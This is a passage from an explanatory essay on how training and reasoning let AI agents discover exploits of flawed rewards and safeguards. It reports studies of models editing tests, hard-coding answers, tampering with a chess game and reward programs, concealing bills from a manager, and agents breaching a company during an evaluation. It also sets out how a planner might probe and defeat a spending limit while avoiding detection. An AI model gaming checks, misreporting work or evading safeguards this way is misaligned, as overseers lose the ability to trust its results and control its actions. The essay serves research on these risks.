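The search depends on the network, since it mostly explores moves to which the network already gives high probabilities. A strong move with a probability near zero may never be explored, so AlphaZero adds random noise to the probabilities before searching. A mistake shared by the network and the search can also survive training, as KataGo's misjudgement of rings did.

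The general method predates AlphaZero's chess results. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) calls it expert iteration, where the slow search is the expert and the fast network is the apprentice. The network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network then makes the next search better, which *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes as mutual improvement. DeepMind (2017) reported that each round improved AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, only slightly. Together, these improvements produced a program stronger than any human player. MuZero, from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), replaces the exact rules with a learned model, which extends the method to environments whose rules nobody has written down.

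### How planning changes what training can learn

The same mechanism can operate in an agent that reasons in words before it acts. Reasoning makes the agent more likely to try some distant behaviour, and if that behaviour earns a reward, an ordinary local update makes the behaviour even more likely.

An agent acting from habit completes the six-step exploit once in $10^{12}$ episodes. If the agent writes a plan first, the plan describes the exploit once in 100 episodes, and the agent carries it out. The table compares the two cases, assuming a reward of 10 and a million episodes a day in both.

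| | Acting from habit | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per episode | 1 in $10^{12}$ | 1 in 100 |
| Average wait for the first success | 2,700 years | 9 seconds |
| Contribution to the gradient entry | $10^{-11}$ | 0.1 |

We can treat the decision to write this plan or some other plan as a single choice. With a learning rate of 0.1, no baseline and no reward for other plans, seven successes raise the probability of the exploit from 1% to above 90%. This takes about 120 episodes on average, or less than 11 seconds. The update rule is the same in both columns.

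Methods that give language models hints during training rely on this effect. They help with questions where every answer in a group fails, so GRPO provides no learning signal. The hints in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) change only which answers the model samples, not the reward. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), starting the answer with a full solution raised the average reward on hard mathematics problems from 0.091 to 0.790.

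*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a formula for how much guidance helps. The model makes $K$ attempts without help, each with a chance $p$ of success. If all of them fail, it makes $K_g$ attempts with guidance, each with a chance $s$. The probability that guidance supplies the first success is

$$(1-p)^K\,\big[1 - (1-s)^{K_g}\big]$$

With $p = 10^{-12}$, $s = 0.01$ and eight attempts of each kind, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 7.7%. With sixteen attempts without guidance, it would be $1.6 \times 10^{-11}$. In the paper's simulation, training without guidance worked on the easy problems but made no progress on the hard ones.

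A success found with guidance doesn't automatically teach the model to succeed without it. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) reweights guided samples to improve unguided performance. An exact correction weights each sample by its probability without guidance divided by its probability with guidance. For the six-step exploit, that weight is $10^{-12}/10^{-2} = 10^{-10}$, which shrinks the update to almost nothing. AlphaZero avoids this problem because its network imitates the search directly. An agent that always reasons before acting avoids it too, because its plan is part of its behaviour, so training can reinforce the plan along with the actions.

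Reasoning can't make every exploit easy to sample, because the model also generates the reasoning. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies learners that can use a base model only by sampling from it. It proves that the minimum computation any such learner needs grows as the base model's coverage of near-optimal answers gets worse. Under further assumptions, a learner that explores an answer piece by piece depends on the probability of each piece rather than that of the whole answer. An exploit made of plausible steps is therefore much easier to find than one that needs an idea the model would almost never write down.

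### Supplying the idea in advance

People can also supply the idea for an exploit. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking (exploiting a flawed reward) in reinforcement learning environments the company used in production. They gave models prior knowledge of exploits in two ways, either by describing the exploits in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, or by training the model beforehand on synthetic documents that contain the relevant facts. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) follows both methods.

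Later work suggests that training can build on very little prior exposure to exploits. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which a model learned to imitate demonstrations, about 1% of which were exploits. This primed the model to exploit its reward in later reinforcement learning.

Planning or prior knowledge adds little if a model already tries an exploit often enough. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models that could rewrite the tests for their own code learned to do so during training without any prompt suggesting it. Reducing how often a model tries an exploit should make it less likely to learn the exploit. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a reward hacking rate of 49.8% after a model discovered an exploit in training, and a much lower rate with a method that discourages such behaviour. The researchers suspect that the method works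 because the model samples the exploit less often, which gives training fewer chances to reinforce it.

### Choosing what to try

An agent's gradients depend partly on which actions it chooses. If the purchasing agent's world model wrongly predicts that the bank will refuse a second account, its planner will never propose opening one, so training has no result that could correct the prediction. The same kind of error could also keep the agent from a useful action. Sutton's bonus for neglected actions and AlphaZero's noise are both meant to prevent this.

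An agent could in principle influence its training on purpose. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a language model might strategically change what it explores during reinforcement learning to affect the result.

### What remains local

Each update in these systems, including AlphaZero, still moves the parameters only a short way along a gradient, as in training on labelled photographs. But the update can strengthen behaviour very different from what the network usually does, because the search has already found it. The small size of the parameter changes is therefore a poor guide to which exploits training can reach.

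A planner's search is still influenced by the policy it starts from. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the solution to an optimisation problem that rewards good moves but penalises departures from the network's current probabilities. Search is thus similar to a policy update, and how far it moves from the current policy depends on its design.

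The systems also differ in what decides whether a proposal gets reinforced.

| System | Source of proposals | Basis for reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna | Current policy or random actions | Real and predicted rewards |
| Dreamer | Current policy | Predicted rewards |
| AlphaZero | Tree search guided by the network | Search results and the outcomes of games |
| Agent that reasons before acting | Its own written plans | Rewards for actions it carries out |

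Dreamer can reinforce an exploit that exists only in its world model, at least until new experience corrects the model. If only real actions earn rewards, training removes these false exploits and keeps the ones that work, as Branwen's slow outer process does. The agent then comes to use the working exploits by habit.

Those habits can also remain after the planning stops. Dreamer acts without looking ahead, and AlphaZero's network can immediately propose a move that originally took a search to find. If the purchasing agent learned to split bills by reasoning about the limit, further training could teach it to split them without writing any plan. Its reasoning might then show no sign of how the exploit began, and it might still split payments in two with the reasoning turned off.

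## Experiments on exploits found by training and by reasoning

When a language model exploits a flaw while reasoning, it may have discovered the exploit through that reasoning, or the reasoning may only accompany a habit that training reinforced. The text the model writes before acting isn't enough to tell which happened. For example, an agent that learned to split payments during training could still write out a plan for splitting them that reads as if the agent had just thought of it.

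Experimenters can separate the two sources of exploits, training and reasoning, by changing one and keeping the other fixed. To test reasoning, they run the same model on the same tasks with different amounts of reasoning. To test training, they compare models that were trained differently but use the same amount of reasoning. The second comparison is harder to control because training also changes how a model reasons.

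Even perfect versions of both tests might not divide the responsibility. Suppose a model had these exploit rates:

| | Little reasoning | Much reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1% | 2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2% | 20% |

Reasoning adds 1 percentage point before training and 18 after it. Likewise, training adds 1 point when the model reasons little and 18 when it reasons a lot. Most of the 20% therefore comes from the combination and can't be attributed to either one alone.

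Exploit rates also depend on both how often a model notices a loophole and how often it then uses it, but only the first matters for which exploits it can reach. A model that always notices a loophole and uses it one time in ten has the same exploit rate as a model that notices it one time in ten and always uses it.

### Reflection with fixed parameters

An early experiment came close to testing reasoning alone. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave OpenAI models five tasks adapted from a study by Carson Denison and colleagues, in which only an exploit earns a high reward. In the mildest task, the model gets the reward for agreeing with a user's philosophical views, and in the next, for praising a user's bad poems. In two more, it gets the reward only if it falsely says that a checklist for an expensive experiment is complete. In the last task, the model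 can alter the program that computes its reward.

In the baseline, every attempt started from scratch. In the other condition, a model that failed saw its reward, reflected on how to do better and tried again with its earlier attempts still in its context, without any change to its parameters.

On the harder checklist task, GPT-4o-mini never used the exploit in about 10,000 separate attempts, but with reflection it used it in 2% of its sequences of attempts. For GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, reflection raised the rate from just above zero to as much as 97%. The more capable models generally needed fewer rounds. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all five tasks, and with reflection these models found every exploit except altering the reward program.

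More attempts don't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini. It had no success in 10,000 attempts, so its success rate per attempt is probably below 0.03%, and even ten independent attempts would produce a success less than 0.3% of the time.

But the models with reflection also had more information, since each low reward was evidence that the honest answer had failed. They were learning from real trials as well as from thinking. The experiment did not separate the two, because it had no condition with rewards but no reflection. The instructions also told the model that it was in training and where to find the training code, which made the reward more prominent than in ordinary use. *COBALT* (2026) reports that recent models still show the effect in a narrower setting, exploiting incorrect test feedback even when they can only revise their own code.

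McKee-Reid and colleagues then compared two ways of training GPT-4o-mini, each with the same budget of output tokens. Both methods worked through the first four tasks in order, collecting successful attempts at each task and training the model on them before moving to the next. One method used single attempts, while the other allowed up to five attempts with reflection and kept only the one that succeeded. The table lists how many successful examples each of the three runs collected. A dash means the run had stopped for lack of examples.

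| Task | Single attempts | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing about philosophy | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Praising poems | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| Checklist, easier version | –, –, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| Checklist, harder version | –, –, 342 | 78, 144, – |

Reflection wasted tokens on the easiest task, where single attempts produced almost four times as many examples. It became useful once successes were rare.

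The researchers tested every model the same way, on single attempts without reflection, so the tests compare the training methods. In two of the three training runs with reflection, the model sometimes altered its reward program, while models trained on single attempts never did. Reflection had supplied examples, and training had turned them into behaviour that no longer needed reflection, much as AlphaZero's network learns moves from its search. But this evidence is weak. If the training method made no difference, both runs with tampering would still fall in the reflection group one time in five. The experiment also used only one small model, trained on data made up entirely of exploits.

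### Comparing models that differ in both ways

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) asked agents to win against a strong chess engine. The agents could run commands on the computer that held the game, so they could tamper with the game instead of playing it. OpenAI's o1-preview attempted this without a hint in about 37% of games and DeepSeek's R1 in about 11%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after a hint that normal play wouldn't work.

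The two models that needed no hint reason at length before acting, which suggests that reasoning helped them find the exploit. But they had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of that training. The samples were also small, there was only one kind of task, and the models came from different developers. The other two models tried the exploit once they were told they couldn't win normally, so they were capable of it and had lacked either the idea or the motive.

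Coding tests provide larger samples. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. The instructions give the specification priority over the tests, so any program that passes must have cheated. There are two sets of tasks, one with 103 short programming problems and the other with 349 repairs to real software. Each set has one version that changes the expected result of a single test and another that adds a test contradicting an existing one.

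GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software tasks with a changed test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the short problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models also wrote programs with special handling for the test cases.

Zhong and colleagues kept reasoning effort at a medium setting, so their results can't show its effect, but they do show how much exploit rates depend on instructions. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under a strict prompt that told it to stop and report any flawed test. The model's parameters and the available exploits were the same in both cases. GPT-5 could evidently still find the exploit under the strict prompt, so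 the 1% rate reveals little about which exploits it can reach.

Letting models flag a task for a human and stop had a similar effect. GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory software tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate across all the models from 33% to 38%.

### Habits from notes

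A model can also pick up a habit after training ends. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) let Claude models keep notes between sessions. In ten practice sessions, a program was correct and locked but its test was out of date, so the right fix was to update the test. The models then tried 348 of ImpossibleBench's contradictory software tasks.

Without notes, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 29% of them. With its own notes from the practice sessions, it cheated on 74%. The increase was 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5, the most capable of the five, went only from 18% to 19%. Nobody had adjusted any parameters or rewarded any cheating.

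Another experiment used 50 programs with broken safeguards, such as a faulty permission check, and tests that correctly detected the faults. In 82% of attempts with notes from practice sessions, Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault. It did so in 3% of attempts without any memory, and in under 1% with full transcripts of the sessions instead of notes. In its notes, Sonnet 5 had recorded a repair that suited one situation as a general procedure.

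Memory makes it harder to tell whether an exploit came from training or from reasoning. If the purchasing agent had once split a bill with permission and noted "split large bills", a later split would come from that note, not from its parameters or fresh reasoning about the limit. An experiment that compares reasoning levels therefore also has to control what the model remembers.

### More reasoning effort

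Many models let users set the amount of reasoning, so experiments can vary it without retraining. Extra reasoning could increase exploitation by giving a model more chance to find an exploit, or reduce it by giving the model more chance to notice that the exploit is wrong.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested this in eight settings. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an agent must summarise an article whose file is empty, and a loose automatic check will accept an invented summary. All six models with adjustable effort exploited these settings more often at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

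The average combines opposite effects of reasoning. Every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced its exploit rate. In the sales setting, more reasoning made Claude models exploit less but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exploit more. The two Claude models also had their highest exploit rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning. At least some of these exploits therefore seem to be quick responses that a little reasoning can prevent.

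The increase was clearer on logic puzzles. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models to find a general rule for which trains travel east, such as "trains with a red car". A checker that only compares each train with its correct label would also accept a list of the eastbound trains. To catch such shortcuts, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the answer again, a test that a real rule passes and a list of names fails. The table gives GPT-5-mini's results on 1,000 puzzles, with the number of genuine solutions calculated from the published percentages.

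| Reasoning effort | Genuine solutions | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | about 550 | 0 |
| Medium | about 680 | 32 |
| High | about 800 | 84 |

Greater effort led to more shortcuts, but it added about three times as many genuine solutions. Most of the shortcuts were on the hardest puzzles, so the model may have listed the trains when it couldn't find a rule. The full GPT-5 model solved slightly more puzzles than GPT-5-mini at high effort and took only four shortcuts, so a model that can find shortcuts evidently won't necessarily use them often.

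The clearest null result comes from office work. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, on 14 tasks at the lowest and highest effort they compared. Each task included an item that the agent couldn't complete within the rules and a forbidden tool that would complete it. In one task, an invoice had no contract, so the agent was supposed to suspend it. The agents never used the forbidden tool in 840 runs.

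This is good evidence that the models follow clear rules in simple tasks, but weak evidence about reasoning. In most runs, the agent set the item aside before learning that the forbidden tool would count towards its target, or never learned this at all. It knew this while the item was still open in only 30 runs, 28 of them at high effort, which leaves only two at low effort for comparison. Even at the highest setting, the models typically wrote only 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning. The prompt also named the tool and prohibited it, so the models had nothing to discover.

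*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) compared written reasoning with direct answers from the same model on the same prompt. In models with some training on exploits, reasoning strengthened internal signals associated with reward hacking in the Llama and Falcon families, but had a weaker or opposite effect in Qwen. A stronger signal doesn't necessarily mean a higher exploit rate.

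Task difficulty may explain part of the variation. In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models exploited flaws more often as the games became harder, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results are compatible because making a solvable game harder makes the honest route less attractive, while Zhong and colleagues' tasks could not be passed honestly, so a larger software task only meant more code to understand before cheating.

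### Different training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later model exploited its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. The larger rise in coding settings fits the training data, which included many mathematics and coding problems.

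In three of the pairs, however, only the later model reasoned before answering, so reasoning changed along with training. Some of the earlier models also struggled with the more complicated tasks and could fail before they reached the exploit. In the fourth pair, from the OLMo family, both models reasoned. This pair is the closest to a fair test of training, and it had the smallest increase, 32%. But the earlier OLMo model had learned from the written reasoning of two models already trained with reinforcement learning, so it may have picked up some of their behavior. The later one also had another kind of training besides reinforcement learning.

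The same problem affects a comparison of two DeepSeek models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026). V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3 with reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. The paper calls this strong evidence that such training is associated with exploits. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls it suggestive evidence about one model family. The survey's description seems fairer because R1-Zero also learned to reason at length.

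In a cleaner experiment, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train puzzles, changing only the checker that determined the reward. The weak checker accepted lists of trains, and the strict one rejected them. For about 250 steps, the copy trained with the weak checker earned similar scores from both checkers. After that, its score from the weak checker kept rising while its score from the strict one levelled off. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. The copy trained with the strict checker developed almost no gap.

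Both copies began with the same parameters and reasoned before answering, so the difference in reward must have caused the gap, unless it arose by chance in a single pair of runs. The result doesn't show how the first successful list arose. The model may have thought of listing the trains while reasoning about a hard puzzle, and only the weak checker would have rewarded the list.

Helff and colleagues' comparison of existing models also fits the idea that training and reasoning together cause shortcuts. Shortcuts appeared only in models trained with verifiable rewards, and GPT-5-mini took them only when it reasoned for longer, with none at low effort. Three Ministral models that reason but, according to the researchers, had no such training took no shortcuts. However, the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and the Ministral models produced correctly formed answers only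 about half the time.

How hard an exploit is to work out can affect when training finds it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tested a loophole in which a hint revealed the answer. The researchers disguised the hint as a calculation of up to three steps. Models took longer to exploit the disguised hints, but their reward eventually came close to the maximum in every version. Models will sometimes sample a calculation this short, so the result is weak evidence about exploits that almost never appear in their attempts.

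Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't tell how much exploitation comes from specific exploits that training reinforced and how much from the general style of reasoning that training teaches. Answering that would require developers to search their training records for similar exploits. It would also help to test one model before and after training, at several reasoning levels, on an exploit that isn't obvious. The exploit was easy to see in most of these experiments, so they measured models' willingness to use exploits better than their ability to find them.

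### Cheating and the measurement of ability

By 2026, exploits were frequent enough to interfere with measurements of what models can do. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. For example, the model had obtained information about hidden tests. Its estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

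| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheat as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust, but judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals.

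The evaluation wasn't designed to determine whether the model had learned these exploits in training or worked them out during the test. METR had access to the model's unedited reasoning, and it considered OpenAI's decision not to train against that reasoning a good sign, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. It also warned that fewer visible exploits in future models might mean better concealment rather than better behaviour. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

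In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, apparently out of interest in how to satisfy the evaluation's scorer, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

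## The argument that a planner is the stronger adversary

A safeguard that survives a long training run can look well tested. The following argument says that a planner might still defeat it:

1. Training changes a system by using local information about behaviour that the system has sampled.
2. A capable planner can evaluate behaviour that nobody has ever sampled.
3. Some flaws in safeguards are far from ordinary behaviour and give no intermediate reward.
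4. A planner whose goal conflicts with a safeguard can represent the safeguard in its world model and look for such flaws.

Withstanding training therefore doesn't show that a safeguard would withstand a planner. The safeguard may have no flaw, but training may have been a poor way to look for one.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the purchasing agent's $1,000 limit has a particular flaw. If the flaw exists, some process finds it with probability $p$ on each attempt. After $n$ attempts without success, the chance that the flaw exists is

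$$\frac{(1-p)^n}{1 + (1-p)^n}$$

| Process | Chance of finding the flaw per attempt | Failed attempts | Remaining chance that the flaw exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, when the flaw is close to ordinary behaviour | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Practically zero |
| Training, when the flaw takes six unfamiliar steps | 1 in $10^{12}$ | 1,000,000 | Just under 50% |
| A planner looking for the six-step flaw | 1 in 100 | 500 | 0.7% |

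A million training episodes without an exploit almost rule out the nearby flaw, but they don't change how likely we should think the six-step flaw is. Five hundred attempts by the planner are much better evidence about whether the six-step flaw exists.

The last row holds only if the planner has a 1% chance per attempt. If its world model omits whatever makes the flaw work, the chance may be zero, in which case we learn nothing from its failures. We also learn little from a weak planner's failures about what a stronger one would find.

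### Many trials and no understanding

The argument relies only on the claim that reinforcement learning can't reinforce an exploit until the system has sampled it, or some part of it that earns a reward. *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that gradient descent converges to a single local minimum and cannot explore other regions of the loss landscape. That overstates the limits of real training, where noise and chains of small improvements can take a model a long way.

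One objection is that training makes up for this with an enormous number of trials, and that it can find an exploit without any understanding of why it works. For example, evolution found the radio receiver on Bird and Layzell's circuit board, which a planner with a standard simulator would have missed. Each process can reach flaws that the other misses, which is a good reason not to rank them on a single scale. A safeguard that has withstood a planner might still fail under training. But a clean training record doesn't show that a safeguard will withstand a planner, because even a billion trials are too few to expect a behaviour with a probability of $10^{-12}$ to appear.

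A more serious difficulty is that training and planning often happen together. If the purchasing agent reasons before it acts during training, its samples include the plans it thinks of. A limit that survives this training has already been tested against a planner, so the absence of exploits is stronger evidence that the limit works.

The size of the difference depends on how the agent in use compares with the agent in training. It may have become better at planning by the end of training. Its users may give it more time to reason, or access to the bank's manual, which it lacked in training. It may also have had no reason to attack the limit during training if none of its tasks included a bill above $1,000.

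### When a failed attempt may be the last

A planner may take too long to find a flaw, or it may find one that exists only in its world model.

Acting on a plan adds a risk that training in a simulator doesn't have. The simulator resets after each failure, but a company may withdraw the agent's access after the first suspicious payment. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the loopholes that the planner believes in are real, and people detect each failed attempt with probability $d$. If the planner keeps trying new loopholes until one works or somebody catches it, its chance of success is

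$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,d}$$

With $q$ at 20%, the planner succeeds 96% of the time if people notice only 1% of failures, 33% if they notice half, and 20% if they notice them all. Investigating failed attempts therefore protects a safeguard even when nobody knows where its flaws are.

The planner can improve its odds by testing parts of its plan harmlessly. For example, a purchasing agent can ask the bank whether each account has its own limit, which is an ordinary question. The planner might also decide that a 20% chance isn't worth the risk and do nothing. The limit would then hold because of the monitoring, and a planner with a better model of the bank could still exploit the flaw.

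### How common are distant flaws?

The argument matters little in practice if safeguards rarely have flaws that are both far from ordinary behaviour and give no reward until the last step of the exploit. Lists of known exploits can't establish how common such flaws are, because many of the entries come from training runs, which don't reveal flaws that training can't reach.

KataGo's weakness against ring attacks is the clearest example of a flaw that survived a huge amount of training. But an adversary could find it by learning largely through gradient training, as KataGo did, against a different series of opponents. How hard a flaw is to find therefore depends on the search process as well as on the safeguard.

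Distant flaws can matter even if they are rare, because an attacker needs only one. If there are 200 independent routes around a safeguard and each has a 1% chance of being open, there is an 87% chance that at least one is open. A simpler safeguard can have fewer routes around it. If the bank applied the $1,000 limit to everything the company paid one supplier in a month, neither splitting a bill nor opening a second account would get around it.

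Researchers could plant flaws that take different numbers of unrewarded steps to exploit, and compare which ones training and planning reach. This would not show how many such flaws real safeguards contain. Estimating that number would require searching real safeguards, and the estimate would depend on how good the search was.

### The ability to search doesn't supply a goal

Being able to represent a spending limit and its flaws doesn't give a planner a reason to exploit those flaws. Similarly, an auditor may know a dozen ways to steal from a company and never use any of them.

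However, the conflict between a goal and a safeguard can be slight. The planner split the $1,800 bill because its score counted only speed, and getting the manager's signature would have caused a delay. If the score also subtracted 20 for any plan that kept a large bill from the manager, splitting the bill would score −11 instead of 9, and asking for the signature would be the best plan, with a score of 7. The planner would be just as able to find the exploit but would no longer choose it.

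This repair works only if the score detects every way of keeping a bill from the manager. A planner that searches widely enough might find a way the score doesn't detect, and the scoring rule would then be the flawed safeguard.

### Turner on agents that fool themselves

Alex Turner thinks this worry depends on a mistaken picture of how agents make decisions. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he argues that building a grading rule that no plan can exploit is unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural.

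He distinguishes between wanting something and wanting a high rating for it. Suppose an agent cares only about how many diamonds an expert would expect a plan to produce. This agent benefits from any plan that confuses the expert into naming a huge number. An agent that wants diamonds doesn't benefit, because a confused estimate produces no diamonds. If this second agent can predict where its own thinking will lead, it has a reason to avoid lines of thought that would mislead it, much as people who overspend when hungry may decide to eat before they shop.

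Turner accepts that such an agent would sometimes choose a plan it had overrated. He expects the errors to be small if the agent compares a few sensible plans, and extreme only if it searches every possible plan for the highest rating. In his rough sketch of an agent that wants diamonds, the agent starts with an empty plan, thinks of five changes, adopts one that leads to more predicted diamonds, and repeats. This search by small imagined changes is less likely than a search of all plans to arrive at a bizarre plan that only looks good, though it could also miss an excellent plan very different from the agent's current one.

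Rohin Shah, a co-author of the MONA paper, agreed that an agent with the right values would try not to fool itself, but asked how training would give it those values. If the trainers reward the agent for a picture that they mistake for a diamond, it may learn to value pictures of diamonds. It would then pursue pictures competently and make no mistake by its own standards. Shah also thought that considering only two or three plans does not by itself make an agent safe, because safety depends on how the agent comes up with them.

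Shah found it hard to see why the agent in Turner's sketch wasn't also searching for a high rating, since it keeps whichever changes score better. Turner replied that the part of an agent that proposes plans isn't independent of its goals. An agent rewarded for diamonds learns to think of plans about making diamonds, while one rewarded for high ratings learns to think of plans about the rater. He admitted that he couldn't define the difference precisely. Shah answered that comparing the two designs would then require examining the rewards each agent received in training, which Turner's argument had mostly left out.

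Turner's point about proposals fits the evidence that a system's history affects which ideas it samples, and it gives a reason to expect that some planners wouldn't look for flaws in their own scoring. But a spending limit is outside the agent. An agent that wants to pay bills quickly has no reason to deceive itself about how quickly a payment will clear, though it could still have a reason to look for a gap in the limit. Turner's argument is a reason to worry less about the limit only if the agent also values what the limit is for, and Shah asked how training would reliably achieve that.

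### Vendrov on whether training produces planners

The argument assumes there is a planner. People can build one, as AlphaZero's designers did, but whether gradient descent would produce one inside a network is a separate question.

One reason to expect a network to learn to plan is that a search procedure can be very compact. The network could store a goal and a method for finding actions that achieve it, instead of the right response to every situation. If training favours simple solutions, it might favour this one.

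Ivan Vendrov disputes this in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022). By "search" he means evaluating several candidates and returning the best. He argues that a short program can still take a lot of computation to run. His extreme example is a sorting program that shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but for a list of ten different items it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

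Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is fixed in advance. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 steps in sequence and 100 million multiplications and additions per step. Any computation it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for improving its direct response. If such a network evaluated all 4,096 candidate sequences for the six-step exploit side by side, it would have only about 24,000 operations per step for each. Vendrov expects training to produce something more like a large collection of rules of thumb.

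He allows for exceptions, such as a maze that changes every time, where there may be no useful rules of thumb and search could be worth the computation. His argument is also compatible with systems that pursue goals without search. A thermostat compares the actual temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference without considering alternatives, and training might produce far more sophisticated systems of that kind.

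Wentworth, who doesn't equate search with comparing complete plans, replied with two reasons why training would favour search. First, a compact mechanism uses fewer parameters and leaves the rest free to vary, so more parameter settings implement it and training is more likely to find one. Second, each subgoal is itself a planning problem, so a network can reuse a single general search procedure many times.

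Vendrov questioned whether training favours short descriptions. He thought it favours functions that are small by a mathematical measure of size, which isn't the same as having a short description. He also noted that people solving a hard problem may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, which he wouldn't call very search-like, so part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. *Searching for Search* (2022) took the even more cautious position that researchers had very little idea which algorithms networks learn and no clear account of what "search" includes.

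Whether a system can find an exploit depends less on whether we call it a planner than on whether it can evaluate an action it has never taken. A system that works backward from "some account needs an unused limit" could think of a second account without comparing thousands of plans. Vendrov's budget also applies only to a single run of the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning runs the network again for every token, so it can describe one plan, note the likely result and go on to the next. Even if he is right about a single run, a planner can still arise from many runs in succession, or somebody can build one.

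### Backchaining to local search

adamShimi (2020), in *The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment*, describes a technique he learned from Evan Hubinger for checking whether training could produce a proposed failure. The researcher starts with the failure and works backward to a situation in which small training steps would lead to it. This helps separate failures that ordinary training could produce from ones that merely occur to a person thinking like an attacker.

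adamShimi's example is a system that earns its reward when a camera sees his friend Tom smiling. The system could hold a picture of a smiling Tom in front of the camera. He argues that this strategy is probably a local minimum of the loss, since small changes to it would make the loss worse. It is also simpler than most ways of making a real person smile. He therefore expects training to find such exploits often, and he points to published lists of similar cases.

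The example also doesn't explain how training would reach the strategy. If the strategy is a local minimum, that only explains why training would tend to stay there after reaching it. A system that has never picked up a picture gets no reward for reaching towards one. A complete account would describe either a chain of rewarded intermediate behaviours or a reasonable chance of sampling the whole strategy. With that addition, the technique is a useful check on the claim that training will find a given exploit.

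adamShimi suggests several reasons why a researcher might not find any such route. The researcher may have overlooked one. The failure itself may be very unlikely unless learning methods change completely. Or the question may not apply, because the problem isn't a specific behaviour of a trained system.

Small gradient steps may never reward a failure that arises at run time, but they can reward the abilities that later produce it. Nate Soares makes this argument in *Deep Deceptiveness*, about an AI system trained not to deceive its developers. He argues that such a system also learns general ways of thinking, such as looking at a problem from another angle, or translating it into a simpler form and solving it there. Each is useful and harmless on its own. Training can build them up gradually on problems unrelated to deception, and they may combine into a deceptive plan only after they are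 fully developed.

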